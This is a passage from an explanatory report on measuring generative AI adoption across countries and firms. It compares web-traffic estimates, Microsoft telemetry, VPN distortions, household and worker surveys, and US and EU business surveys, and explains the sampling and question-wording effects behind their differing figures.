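Visits per internet user can be split into visits per ChatGPT user and the share of internet users who use ChatGPT, which can help tell the explanations apart. Heavy users raise the first number but barely change the second, while misplaced users raise the second. Liu and colleagues estimate that in April 2025 Malta led the main countries in visits per ChatGPT user, with 12 a month, which fits heavy use. Singapore led in the share of users, which a few heavy users can't explain. The 2024 ranking combined both parts in one number, so nobody can tell from the ranking alone which explanation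 applies to Brunei.

The three small states were not among the leaders that Liu and colleagues named in 2025, when Singapore, Luxembourg and Lithuania topped a chart of selected countries. Liu and colleagues may have left very small states off the chart, or Semrush may have revised its estimates. Microsoft avoids such outliers by giving a country its own estimate only if it has at least 2 million people, so none of the three small states could have topped its table.

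### China

China's figures are affected by a blocked market and by nearly every other gap in the data. Microsoft reports 15.4% in its pooled table and 20% as a three-month average. The two are consistent because the three-month rate rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the pooled figure averages over that rise. The 20% figure is the better one for mid-2025, and Misra and colleagues calculated that it amounts to more than 195 million users, the most of any country.

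China's official figure for the same time is far higher. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the government-linked body that surveys the country's internet users, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population, and 602 million, or 42.8%, by December. CNNIC surveys people aged six and over, so its numbers are not directly comparable with Microsoft's. But even if only 80% of the 515 million were of working age, they would be about 42% of China's working-age population, twice Microsoft's rate.

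Microsoft's list of products explains part of the gap. Its 19 tools include DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen but not Doubao, Kimi or Tencent's Yuanbao. Liu and colleagues estimated that the three missing websites had 33.1 million, 24.9 million and 17.5 million visits in April 2025, or 75.5 million together. DeepSeek had 295.9 million, of which 20%, or 59 million, came from China. Adding all the traffic of ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen brings the total for the listed Chinese tools to 66.5 million. By these estimates, the missing tools drew more visits than the listed ones drew from China. Many people use several chatbots, so the list does not miss half of all users, but it must miss those who use only Doubao.

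Semrush's figures for China are far too low, as its estimate for Ernie Bot in 2024 had already shown. Microsoft's estimate of AI adoption in China rose from 8% to 20%, or about 117 million additional users, and Misra and colleagues attributed the growth to DeepSeek. But Semrush's figure for DeepSeek in China is 59 million visits, which can't come from more than 59 million people. App use and visits that reached DeepSeek through Baidu, where Semrush's coverage is weakest, probably account for much of the difference.

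Microsoft acknowledges that its telemetry from China is partly limited and that it has to infer phone use from desktop use, so its figure could be too low. CNNIC's count could be too high, because people may say yes after trying a chatbot once or because a shopping or messaging app has an AI feature. None of the three sources gives a reliable rate for China. The true share of working-age people who used a chatbot in a given month of mid-2025 was probably above 20%, and CNNIC's count is nearer to the upper limit.

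VPN use distorts China's own rate less than the omission of domestic tools does. If 20 million people in China used ChatGPT through a VPN and no other AI tool, leaving them out would lower the national rate by two percentage points. Most of them probably also use a domestic chatbot, so the drop would be smaller. Those 20 million people could have a much larger effect on the rates of the places where their VPNs make them appear to be.

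### Russia, Iran and Hong Kong

Microsoft estimates AI adoption in Russia at 7.6%, but warns that its telemetry from the country is limited. Argentina and Mexico, which have similar GDP per person, have rates of 17.8% and 16.7%. Russians may use AI less, but the gap could also arise if many Russian computers sent Microsoft no data or unrepresentative data. OpenAI's ranking leaves out Russia, so it can't be used to check Microsoft's estimate.

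Iran's figure, which carries the same warning, is 9.6%. That is close to the figures for Iraq (10.3%) and Algeria (11.3%), where incomes are similar but OpenAI does operate. Either Iranians mostly use tools available in Iran, or Microsoft records some of their VPN use as Iranian, which it could do if it located computers by their settings instead of their IP addresses. Iran has about 60 million working-age people, so 9.6% is nearly 6 million users. If they all used ChatGPT and 2% of them connected through VPN servers in Finland, Finland's rate would rise by more than three percentage points.

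Hong Kong, a rich city of 7.5 million people, is missing from three of the main rankings because Microsoft's table omits it and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has offered its chatbot there. Its users still affect the figures for other places. If 2 million people in Hong Kong used ChatGPT and a fifth of them connected through Singapore, they would add 400,000 users to Singapore's count and raise its rate among working-age people by about nine percentage points.

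### VPN surges and false trends

If the error from VPN use is constant, it distorts a country's adoption level but leaves its growth roughly right. A sudden change in VPN use can make adoption appear to grow when it has not, and bans and age checks can cause such changes within days.

The clearest case involving AI comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass blocks rose, as did the use of Tor. Data that assign users to countries by IP address would show ChatGPT use stopping in Italy that month and rising in neighbouring countries, though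 actual use in Italy probably fell much less.

Laws that have nothing to do with AI can have a similar effect. On 25 July 2025 the United Kingdom began to require age checks on pornography sites and some other services. Proton VPN reported that hourly sign-ups rose by more than 1,400%. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, later estimated that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the change to over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Ofcom's figures are a better guide to the number of users counted in the wrong country, because few people sign up for a VPN in an ordinary hour and so the percentage rise in sign-ups is very large.

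At the peak, about 750,000 extra people used VPNs each day. If 40% of them used a chatbot with the VPN on, 300,000 people would have been counted in another country. That is only 0.7% of the UK's working-age population. But if a third of them had chosen a server in Ireland, Ireland's rate would have risen by nearly three points, twice as much as it rose in Microsoft's series between the first and second quarters of 2026. By November, the number of extra users counted in Ireland would have dropped by about two-thirds, and Ireland's rate would have fallen by two points, even if no one in Ireland had started or stopped using a chatbot.

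Monthly user counts make this worse because they can include the same person in two countries. Someone who uses ChatGPT from London on 25 days and through an Irish server on five may be counted as a unique visitor in both. Ireland's figure then rises while the UK's stays the same, so an analyst can't tell from the British data that the Irish growth is false. Counts of messages or conversations avoid this double counting because each one belongs to a single country.

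Better filters can also create false trends. If Anthropic's provider had added residential proxies to its list as quickly as IPinfo did in 2025, countries that host many proxies would have had fewer conversations in Anthropic's November sample than in its August one, even if real use had stayed the same. Anthropic does not publish the share of conversations that its filter removes from each country, so readers can't check whether that happened.

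An analyst can check whether a surge in a country's ChatGPT visitors comes from people elsewhere by comparing it with traffic to sites that should be steady. If Wikipedia and Google suddenly gain about as many visitors from Ireland as ChatGPT does in the same week, the new visitors are probably people elsewhere connecting through Irish servers. The test works best on a website owner's own logs, because it needs daily or weekly data by country and Similarweb's estimates smooth out sudden changes.

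## Surveys of individuals and workers

Surveys largely avoid the problem of misplaced users because they sample a country's residents. They also cover every product and device and include people who don't use AI. But some people refuse to take part, and those who do may give wrong answers.

### From a sample to a national rate

A statistician begins with a sampling frame, the list from which she draws people, such as a population register or a list of home addresses. Anyone missing from the list has no chance of taking part. In a probability sample, she picks people from the frame at random, so that every member of the population has a known chance of selection. She can then calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth through luck alone. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

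$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share of respondents who use AI and *n* is the number of respondents. If 30% of 1,000 respondents use AI, the margin is 2.8 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many respondents.

The margin-of-error formula doesn't account for people who refuse to answer. Suppose the statistician invites 10,000 people, of whom 3,000 use AI. If half of the users answer but only 40% of the others do, she gets 1,500 users among 4,300 respondents. The response rate is 43%, and the measured adoption rate is 35%, which is five points too high even though the margin of error is only 1.4 points. Inviting more people would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't reduce the five-point error.

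Weighting, which Blank and colleagues used to correct their browsing panel, can remove part of this error. If people under 45 are half of the population but only 40% of respondents, the statistician counts each younger respondent as 1.25 people and each older one as 0.83. If 50% of the younger respondents and 20% of the older ones use AI, weighting raises the estimated adoption rate from 32% to 35%. The correction works only if the younger people who answered use AI about as much as those who refused.

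Weighting also widens the margin of error, because a few respondents with large weights can move the result. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports a margin of 1.6 points for a sample of 5,119 American adults. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of at most 1.4 points, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,750.

### Opt-in panels

Many cheaper polls use an opt-in panel, a group of people who signed up to answer questions, usually online. The pollster invites members until the sample has the right mix of ages, sexes and regions. But nobody knows each person's chance of joining the panel, so the margin of error often reported for these polls has no firm basis.

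An online panel also can't represent people who are offline. If half of a country's adults are online and 40% of those use a chatbot, the true adoption rate is about 20%, but a perfect sample of the online half would give 40%. Setting quotas for villagers or giving them more weight doesn't fix this, because all the villagers on the panel are online. Multiplying the result by the share of adults online would correct it only if panel members use AI as much as other internet users. If 56% of panel members use a chatbot, the corrected figure is 28%, which is still higher than the true rate.

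The same correction is small in rich countries. In 2025, 94% of people in the EU had used the internet in the previous three months, according to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, so a rate of 35% among internet users would equal about 33% of the whole population. Even so, Pew gave tablets and data plans to panel members without home internet until 2024, and it now interviews some people by phone.

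Enthusiasm for technology is harder to correct for. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) surveyed 960 Americans through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The initial sample matched the country on age, sex and ethnicity, but 85% of the final sample had used ChatGPT. In February 2026, 44% of American adults said they ever used it, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). The researchers suspected that Prolific's members know more about technology than most people and that the survey invitation, which had "Generative AI" in its title, attracted people interested in the subject.

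The title is probably only part of the explanation. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recruited 2,500 Prolific members, most of them British, without screening for AI use. About 63% said they used ChatGPT at least once a week.

Some panel members let AI answer for them, and the share varies by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked respondents whether AI had helped them fill in a survey. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 38.8% said yes, while on Prolific nobody did. Those "yes" answers may be careless clicks, but a national poll could not rely on such respondents either way.

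A well-run online panel can come close to a probability sample. Bick and colleagues bought their samples from Bilendi, a commercial panel, and set quotas for sex, age, education, income and region. They dropped anyone who finished in under two minutes or would not promise to give their best answers. They modelled their questionnaire on an American survey that matches official figures for employment, hours and earnings, and whose rate of ChatGPT use is close to Pew's. Nearly all American workers are online, so this match is only weak evidence that online polls are accurate in poorer countries.

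### The main cross-country surveys

Eurostat's household survey is the largest source on AI use by individuals. National statistical offices question people face to face, by phone or online. In 2025 they asked about generative AI for the first time. They surveyed about 330,000 people in the EU that year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026).

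Two other sources cover only people with jobs. One is the European Working Conditions Survey, run by the EU agency Eurofound. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses it to compare 35 countries. The other is the pair of surveys by Bick and colleagues in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Commercial polls have broader coverage. A poll that Ipsos ran for Google in many countries found that 66% of respondents had used an AI tool in the past year, according to PPC Land's *Google says users prefer AI search but is that actually true*.

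| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Reference period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | About 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in the EU | Creating content with generative AI tools | Last three months | 32.7% |
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | About 36,600 workers in 35 countries, probability sample | Using AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" | Not stated | 12% |
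| Bick and colleagues, early 2026 | 20,916 workers in seven countries, opt-in panel | Using generative AI for one's job | Not stated | US 43%, Europe 32% |
| Google and Ipsos, autumn 2025 | Opt-in panels in many countries | Using an AI tool | Last 12 months | 66% |

Eurostat's national rates of AI use vary widely. *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (Eurostat, 2026) puts Denmark first at 48%, followed by Estonia and Malta at 47% and Finland at 46%. The lowest rates were in Romania (17.8%), Italy (19.9%) and Bulgaria (22.5%), according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat: 22.5% of Bulgarians use generative AI tools* (2025). The average national sample has about 12,000 people, so the margin of sampling error is roughly one percentage point. Denmark's rate is clearly higher than Italy's, but the order of Estonia, Malta and Finland could be due to chance.

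Including people aged 65 to 74 lowers the EU figure, because only 7% of them used generative AI, compared with 64% of those aged 16 to 24. If the oldest group makes up 15% of the people surveyed, the rate among those aged 16 to 64 is about 37%, which is the better number to compare with a company's figure for the working-age population.

Most countries conduct the survey interviews between April and June, so the 2025 results mainly describe the first half of that year. Eurostat published them in December. Euronews (2026) reported them as use in "the last three months of 2025", which dated them about half a year too late.

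Most interviews for the European Working Conditions Survey took place in the first half of 2024, when fewer workers used AI. Its method is strong because interviewers visited a random sample of workers in every country and spent about 45 minutes with each. Adoption ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Each country had roughly 1,000 interviews, so the margin of error for Luxembourg is at least 2.5 percentage points. The survey can therefore separate countries with high, middle and low adoption but can't reliably rank countries with similar rates.

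The Ipsos result of 66% describes the poll's respondents and can't be a global rate. Two-thirds of the world's 5.3 billion working-age people would be about 3.5 billion AI users, more than three times Sensor Tower's estimate of monthly users of ChatGPT's app. The poll's one-year reference period is long, its category of "an AI tool" is broad, and its online panel excludes people who are offline. Each of these would raise the result, but we can't tell from the poll how much each one contributes.

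### The gap between American and European workers

In early 2026, 43% of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 36.3% in the United Kingdom, the highest European rate, and 25.6% in Italy, the lowest. Each country had about 3,000 respondents, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain even the gap between the United States and the United Kingdom.

The gap between the United States and Europe is wider when measured by hours of AI use than by the share of people who use it. Bick and colleagues asked users how many days they had used AI in the past week and for how long each day. American workers spent 5.2% of all working hours using it, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and over three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. These shares are rough because respondents chose from ranges such as "1-4 hours", which the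 researchers converted into single values.

American workers also use AI more outside their jobs. Private use in the United States was 11% to 41% higher in relative terms than in the European countries, a smaller gap than the 18% to 68% for use at work.

Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the rate of AI adoption at work rose by 3.6 points in the United States and by between 0.1 and 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. The increases in the three European countries are within the margin of error, so adoption there may not have grown.

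#### The mix of jobs

Part of the gap exists because Americans are more likely to work in the kinds of jobs and firms where AI use is common. Bick and colleagues measured this part with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the difference between two averages into a part due to the make-up of the groups and a remainder.

| | United States | European country |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in office jobs | 60% | 40% |
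| Office workers who use AI | 60% | 50% |
| Other workers who use AI | 20% | 16% |
| All workers who use AI | 44% | 29.6% |

American workers are 14.4 percentage points more likely than European workers to use AI. The share of workers in office jobs is 20 points higher in the United States, and American office workers are 40 points more likely to use AI than other American workers. The difference in the mix of jobs therefore accounts for 8 points (0.20 × 40), or 56% of the gap. The other 6.4 points arise because Europeans use AI less than Americans in the same kind of job.

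The share of the gap explained by the mix of jobs depends on whether the calculation uses American or European adoption rates. Bick and colleagues used American rates throughout, which differ by 40 points between office workers and others. European rates differ by 34 points, and using them, the mix of jobs explains 47% of the gap.

The calculation combined age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size. Across both survey rounds the average gap was 10.9 points, and the make-up of the workforce explained 55% of it. Occupation, industry and firm size accounted for two-thirds of the explained part, and age, sex and education for the rest. The results vary widely between countries. Workforce make-up explains the whole gap for Sweden, while the United Kingdom would have an even lower adoption rate if its workforce had the same make-up as the American one.

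#### Management and encouragement

Bick and colleagues suspected that management practices might explain much of the remainder. They asked workers whether their employers rewarded good performance, based promotions on it and acted on poor performance, and combined the answers into an index. A worker whose employer scored one standard deviation higher was 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI, and the United States had the highest average score.

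The index stopped predicting AI use once the researchers accounted for whether employers encouraged AI, supplied AI tools and offered training. Encouragement had the strongest link to AI use. Among workers with neither tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10% if it did not. In the United States, 42% of employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy.

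With encouragement added, the decomposition explained more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries and 67% in the United Kingdom. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap. This 80% overlaps with the 55% for workforce make-up, because American workers more often work in the kinds of firms that promote AI.

"Explained" is meant only statistically here, and Bick and colleagues are clear that the evidence is correlational. Employers may encourage AI use because their staff already use it, and a worker who uses AI every day is more likely to notice and remember an email from management about it. If so, part of the link runs from use to encouragement, and European employers who copied American ones would close less of the gap than the decomposition suggests.

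### What a "yes" means

Small differences in wording can change a survey result by more than the gap between two countries. In the 2024 working conditions survey, 12% of workers used AI at work. In a telephone survey of EU workers in 2024 and 2025, which Henseke cites, 30% reported using "AI-powered tools" in the last twelve months. The broader phrase and the longer period both raise the number, and growth in AI use between the two surveys may have added a little.

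Henseke also compares the 12% with Eurostat's finding that about 15% of people used generative AI for work in 2025. Eurostat's denominator includes students, pensioners and others without jobs, so its figure understates use among workers. If 62% of people aged 16 to 74 have jobs, 15% of that age group is about 24% of workers, twice the 2024 figure. Much of that difference is probably real growth.

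Eurostat may miss some users because it asks whether people used AI tools "to create content like text, images, programming code, or videos". Someone who asks ChatGPT which washing machine to buy has used generative AI, but might not think she created any content.

Eurostat's figure for Italy looks too low, for this or some other reason. A survey of Italian consumers in April 2024, cited by Bick and colleagues, found that 20.1% had used AI in the last month and 36.7% in the last year. Eurostat's three-month rate should fall between the two even without any growth, but a year later it was 19.9%, below even the one-month rate. The worker survey by Bick and colleagues also put the rate for Italian workers 12.5 points higher than Eurostat did, while the two sources differed by less than four points for France, Sweden and the Netherlands. An error that affects only one country can change the ranking,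 and a larger sample does not prevent such errors.

Question order also affects reported AI use. In their 2025 survey, Bick and colleagues first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked only those who had whether they used it. In early 2026 they asked a random group about use directly, and a larger share of that group reported using AI. One explanation is that some panel members guess that answering "never heard of it" will bring fewer follow-up questions. The researchers gave users more weight in the 2025 data to compensate, so their estimate of growth between the two rounds assumes that the error was the same size in both.

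#### AI that people don't notice

AI-written search summaries reach many people who may not think of them as AI. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that about six in ten visited a search page with such a summary. Bick and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because respondents may overlook AI of this kind. The rates are a lower bound if reading a summary counts as use, but they could be too high or too low under the ITU subgroup's rule, which counts only conscious use.

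#### Memory and usage logs

Researchers can check how well people remember their AI use by asking them to donate their usage logs. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that collected up to 90 days of Chrome browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. AI sites made up 1% of the students' website visits and 0.44% of the public's. The public's estimates of how often they used AI correlated only moderately with their browsing records. The records leave out phone apps, which may explain some of the mismatch.

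People make similar errors when reporting their use of other technology. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites research showing that Facebook users overestimate how long they spend on the site and underestimate how often they visit. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in a national average. This may be why *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a Delft University of Technology thesis that compared groups rather than individuals, found survey answers a workable guide to how much people use ChatGPT.

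Respondents have less to remember when a survey measures an adoption rate, because they only have to say whether they used AI in a given period, but they can still misremember when they last used it. If 9% of people last used a chatbot four or five months ago, and a third of them believe it was within the last three months, the measured three-month rate rises by three percentage points. Infrequent users are the most likely to make this mistake, so it matters most where many people have tried AI once and few use it regularly.

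#### Reluctance to admit use

Some people may hide their AI use because they are ashamed of it. For *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60% said they used AI, but the students put the share among their peers at about 90%. If both answers were accurate, the figures should be nearly equal, because the students and their peers belong to the same population. When the researchers showed this result to other students and asked them to explain it, most cited shame and a fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*.

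The 30-point gap is probably larger than the true under-reporting. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, notes that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. A student who sees three classmates with ChatGPT open may forget the ten who were reading. The true rate could be anywhere between 60% and 90%, and the students' explanations do little to narrow that range, because they knew no more about their classmates than the first group did.

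Sehgal and colleagues tested reluctance more directly, with a list experiment. Respondents see several statements and report how many are true of them, but not which ones. A random half also see a sensitive statement. If the average count is 1.20 without the sensitive statement and 1.34 with it, that statement must be true of about 14% of people, though nobody has individually admitted it.

The sensitive statement was that the person had used AI to help complete a Prolific study. When asked directly, 11.3% said yes, while the list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The list estimate ranges from 9.7% to 18.7%, so people could be underreporting by several percentage points out of shame, but the experiment shows no sign of anything near a 30-point gap. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of such methods, warns that indirect questions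 can confuse people or make a subject seem more sensitive than it is, so a small difference does not prove that people answered honestly.

Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific members who used ChatGPT every week, and found that 68.4% had used it on at least one study. About 63% of the survey sample were weekly users. If those weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the sample had used AI on a study, three times the share that the list experiment found.

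Forgetting may explain more of that difference than dishonesty does. The average member of the 408 had completed about 1,750 studies over several years, and ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the group's submissions. Only 13.5% of the group had used it for 2% or more of their studies, so many of the others could have forgotten a single occasion or thought it too minor to mention. The logs can also be wrong, because the researchers used a language model to identify the assisted studies. If it wrongly flagged one study in 2,000, more than half of the people who had completed an average number of studies would falsely appear to have used AI at least once.

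Under-reporting is probably less of a problem in national surveys than in Sehgal's. Paid participants have a reason to hide that they used AI to complete a study, while few people have much to lose by telling Eurostat that they used ChatGPT. Under-reporting is likely to be most serious among students and in workplaces that ban AI.

Where employers promote AI, people may instead exaggerate their use. Imas agreed, in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, that the direction of the error depends on the setting. Exaggeration could explain part of the gap between American and European workers. If 40% of American workers used AI and one in twenty of the others said "yes" because their employer expected it, the survey would show 43%. The false answers would account for three of the eleven points between the two regions. They would also make employers' encouragement seem to increase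 use more than it does. Bick and colleagues have no logs of their respondents' AI use, so they can't rule this out, though people have little reason to impress anyone in an anonymous online questionnaire.

### Non-users, purposes and personal characteristics

Surveys are the only source that can show why people don't use AI. Eurostat found that 64% of non-users in the EU felt no need for it, so cheaper subscriptions might do little to raise adoption among most of this group. By contrast, a low rank in Microsoft's table could reflect poor internet access, a lack of interest or missing data.

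Surveys also separate uses that look the same in traffic data. In 2025, 25.1% of people in the EU used generative AI for private purposes, 15.1% for work and 9.4% for formal education. These shares add up to 49.6%, but only 32.7% of people used it at all, so many used it for more than one purpose. The mix changes with age. About 40% of people aged 16 to 24 used it for education, while about a fifth of those aged 25 to 64 used it for work, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. A country with many students could therefore have a high adoption rate but little AI use at work.

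Survey answers about what people use AI for are less reliable when the categories are subtle. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) asked 52 people what role AI most often played for them and checked their answers against their donated chat histories. Only 12 were right. People underestimated how often they asked for judgements on personal matters. Eurostat's three broad purposes are probably easier to remember, but answers to a more detailed survey would need to be checked against chat logs.

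Surveys can also show which people use AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have little reliable information about a user's education or occupation, but an interviewer can ask. Bick and colleagues found that workers with a university degree were 25 percentage points more likely to use AI than other workers, and that workers aged 45 or under were 14 percentage points more likely to use it than older ones. In the working conditions survey, 13.8% of men and 9.7% of women used AI at work.

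Henseke grouped the same workers by the share of their occupation's work that a language model could speed up. Adoption was 1.5% in the fifth of workers with the lowest share and nearly 25% in the fifth with the highest. Two countries with different mixes of occupations can therefore have different adoption rates even if people in the same occupation use AI equally often in both. Website traffic and telemetry can't show this because they don't record users' occupations.

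## Surveys of firms

Governments also ask businesses whether they use AI, and one person answers for the whole firm. The share of firms that report using AI can be far above or below the share of workers who use it, even when every answer is correct.

### Counting firms and counting workers

Suppose a country has ten firms. One has 910 workers, the other nine have 10 each, and only the large firm uses AI. The adoption rate among firms is 10%. Weighting each firm by its number of employees gives 91%, the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Neither figure measures how many workers use AI themselves. If 300 people at the large firm use it, the rate among workers is 30%.

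US employment is nearly as concentrated in large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ 27% of workers, according to Allen's Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% and employ 56%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

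Their data come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups. About one in ten replied during the study period. That still gave 117,000 responses, though AI users may have been more or less likely to reply than other firms.

The unweighted rate can also hide growth. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Because 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, the national rate stayed between 17% and 20% while AI use grew among the firms that employ most workers.

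### The transatlantic reversal

Worker surveys put the United States ahead of Europe in AI use, but for two years firm surveys seemed to show the opposite. Eurostat found that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in early 2025, with national rates ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The US rate for the same months was 7%, which would have placed it between Romania and Poland.

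The two surveys were asking different questions.

| | US survey, to October 2025 | US survey, from November 2025 | Eurostat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as use | AI "in producing goods or services" | AI "in any of its business functions" | Any of eight listed AI technologies |
| Period | Last two weeks | Last two weeks | Current use |
| Firms covered | All sizes, no farms | All sizes, no farms | At least 10 employees; no farming, mining or finance |
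| Who should answer | Not specified | Not specified | A manager responsible for IT |
| Result | About 10% in October 2025 | 17.3% in November 2025 | 20% in early 2025 |

Eurostat's list includes text analysis, speech recognition, image recognition and software that writes text or code. Firms that tick any of these then say what they use AI for. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that 35% of the EU's AI-using firms named marketing and sales, 31% the organisation of business processes, and 21% production. Since a fifth of EU firms use AI and about a fifth of those use it in production, about 4% of EU firms would count as users under something like the old American question. The US rate on that measure was higher than the EU's, and only Sweden and Austria had higher rates than the United States.

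The Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use in November 2025, and the measured adoption rate jumped from about 10% to 17%. Under the old wording, the rate had been growing by about 0.3 percentage points a month, so nearly all of the jump came from the new wording.

#### What remains of the gap

The jump was smaller than expected from the European data. Across European countries, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Bick and colleagues applied that ratio to the 7% of US firms using AI in production and projected that 34% used it for some purpose, twice the share measured with the new question. Starting from October's 10%, the same method gives 45%.

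Bick and colleagues think the new question still misses users, and they have some evidence. From December 2023 to February 2024, the Census Bureau also showed firms a list of 18 AI technologies, and 8.8% reported using at least one, compared with 5.0% on the standard question. Part of the difference arises because the list covered the last six months instead of two weeks. Eurostat's question also has the advantage of a list, with no two-week limit.

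The projection may also be too high, because it assumes that American firms understood "producing goods or services" as narrowly as European firms understand production. Eurostat lists production as one of seven purposes, so a firm that uses AI only to write adverts can tick marketing. American firms were asked a single question, and a firm that used AI only for adverts may have answered yes. Many firms probably took the question narrowly, as Bick and colleagues believe the Census Bureau's tests show, but Allen's industry figures suggest that interpretations varied. The new wording raised the rate by 159% in manufacturing, where it is clear what producing goods means, but by only 47% in professional services, where writing a client's report is the service. If some firms read the question broadly, the American lead of 7% to 4% in production is also too large.

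Firm size explains little of the remaining gap. Among US firms with at least 10 employees, the group Eurostat covers, the November rate was 19.4%. The EU's rate was 20%, but that figure is about nine months older. If the EU rate kept growing at its latest pace of 6.5 points a year, it would have reached about 25% by November, some five points above the US rate. It may have grown faster. In Finland, the share of enterprises using AI rose by 17 points in a year, to 55% in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

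Differences in the questions could easily produce a five-point lead. The fairest test is to ask firms on both sides of the Atlantic the same question. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey that did this, with answers from nearly 6,000 senior executives. It found that 78% of US firms used AI, and Bick and colleagues give its German figure as 65%. The United States also leads in the worker surveys. Both rates are far higher than in any official survey, so the comparison between the two countries is more trustworthy than either rate.

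### From 9% to 78% in one country

Estimates for the United States alone vary even more than those for the two continents. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites a 2025 comparison of two adoption rates, about 9% from the Census Bureau and 72% from the consultancy McKinsey. The researchers who compared them attributed the gap to sampling. The Census Bureau used a representative sample, which therefore contained few large firms, while McKinsey used a convenience sample of whoever was easy to reach, which included too many large corporations.

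A survey's wording also affects its adoption rate. McKinsey's later figure of 78% was the share of employers using AI in "at least one business function", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*. A large company can meet that test more easily because it has more functions. If each function has a 10% chance of using AI, independently of the others, a firm with three functions has a 27% chance of counting as a user, and a firm with ten has a 65% chance.

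Firm size and question wording together can't explain the whole gap. With the broad wording, the Census Bureau found that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in spring 2026. Even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, Bonney and colleagues found rates of only 50% to 60%. The rest of the gap probably comes from who agrees to answer a consultancy's questions about AI.

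Allen's note tries to reconcile three American surveys from late 2025.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | About 20,000 businesses per round | Share of firms using AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 adults | Share of workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | Share of workers at firms using language models | 54% |
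| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | Share of workers at firms using any AI | 78% |

Allen finds the 41% and 54% fairly easy to reconcile, because the executives' figure counts every worker at an adopting firm, including those who never use AI. He attributes much of the gap between the executives' figure and the Census Bureau's 18% to firm size. Firms with at least 250 employees gave 27% of the executives' responses but only 2% of the Census Bureau's, and large firms use AI most. He also says that business owners may think the Census question asks only about substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report using AI as proof of efficiency.

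Weighting by firm size explains less than a quarter of the gap between the Census rate of 18% and the 78% in the executives' survey. Weighting the Census rate by employment raises it to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points. Removing the weights from the executives' survey lowers its rate only to 69%. The rest of the gap must come from the questions, the samples and the people answering. In the executives' survey, a firm counts as an adopter if it uses any one of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning.

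Estimates for Europe differ by a similar amount. A Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026 found that 42% of small and mid-sized EU firms used AI or "algorithmic management", according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Eurostat's figure of 20% is more than a year older, but the Eurobarometer survey's broader category also contributes to the gap, because a shift-planning program can be algorithmic management without being AI.

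### Staff who use AI unofficially and managers who answer for the firm

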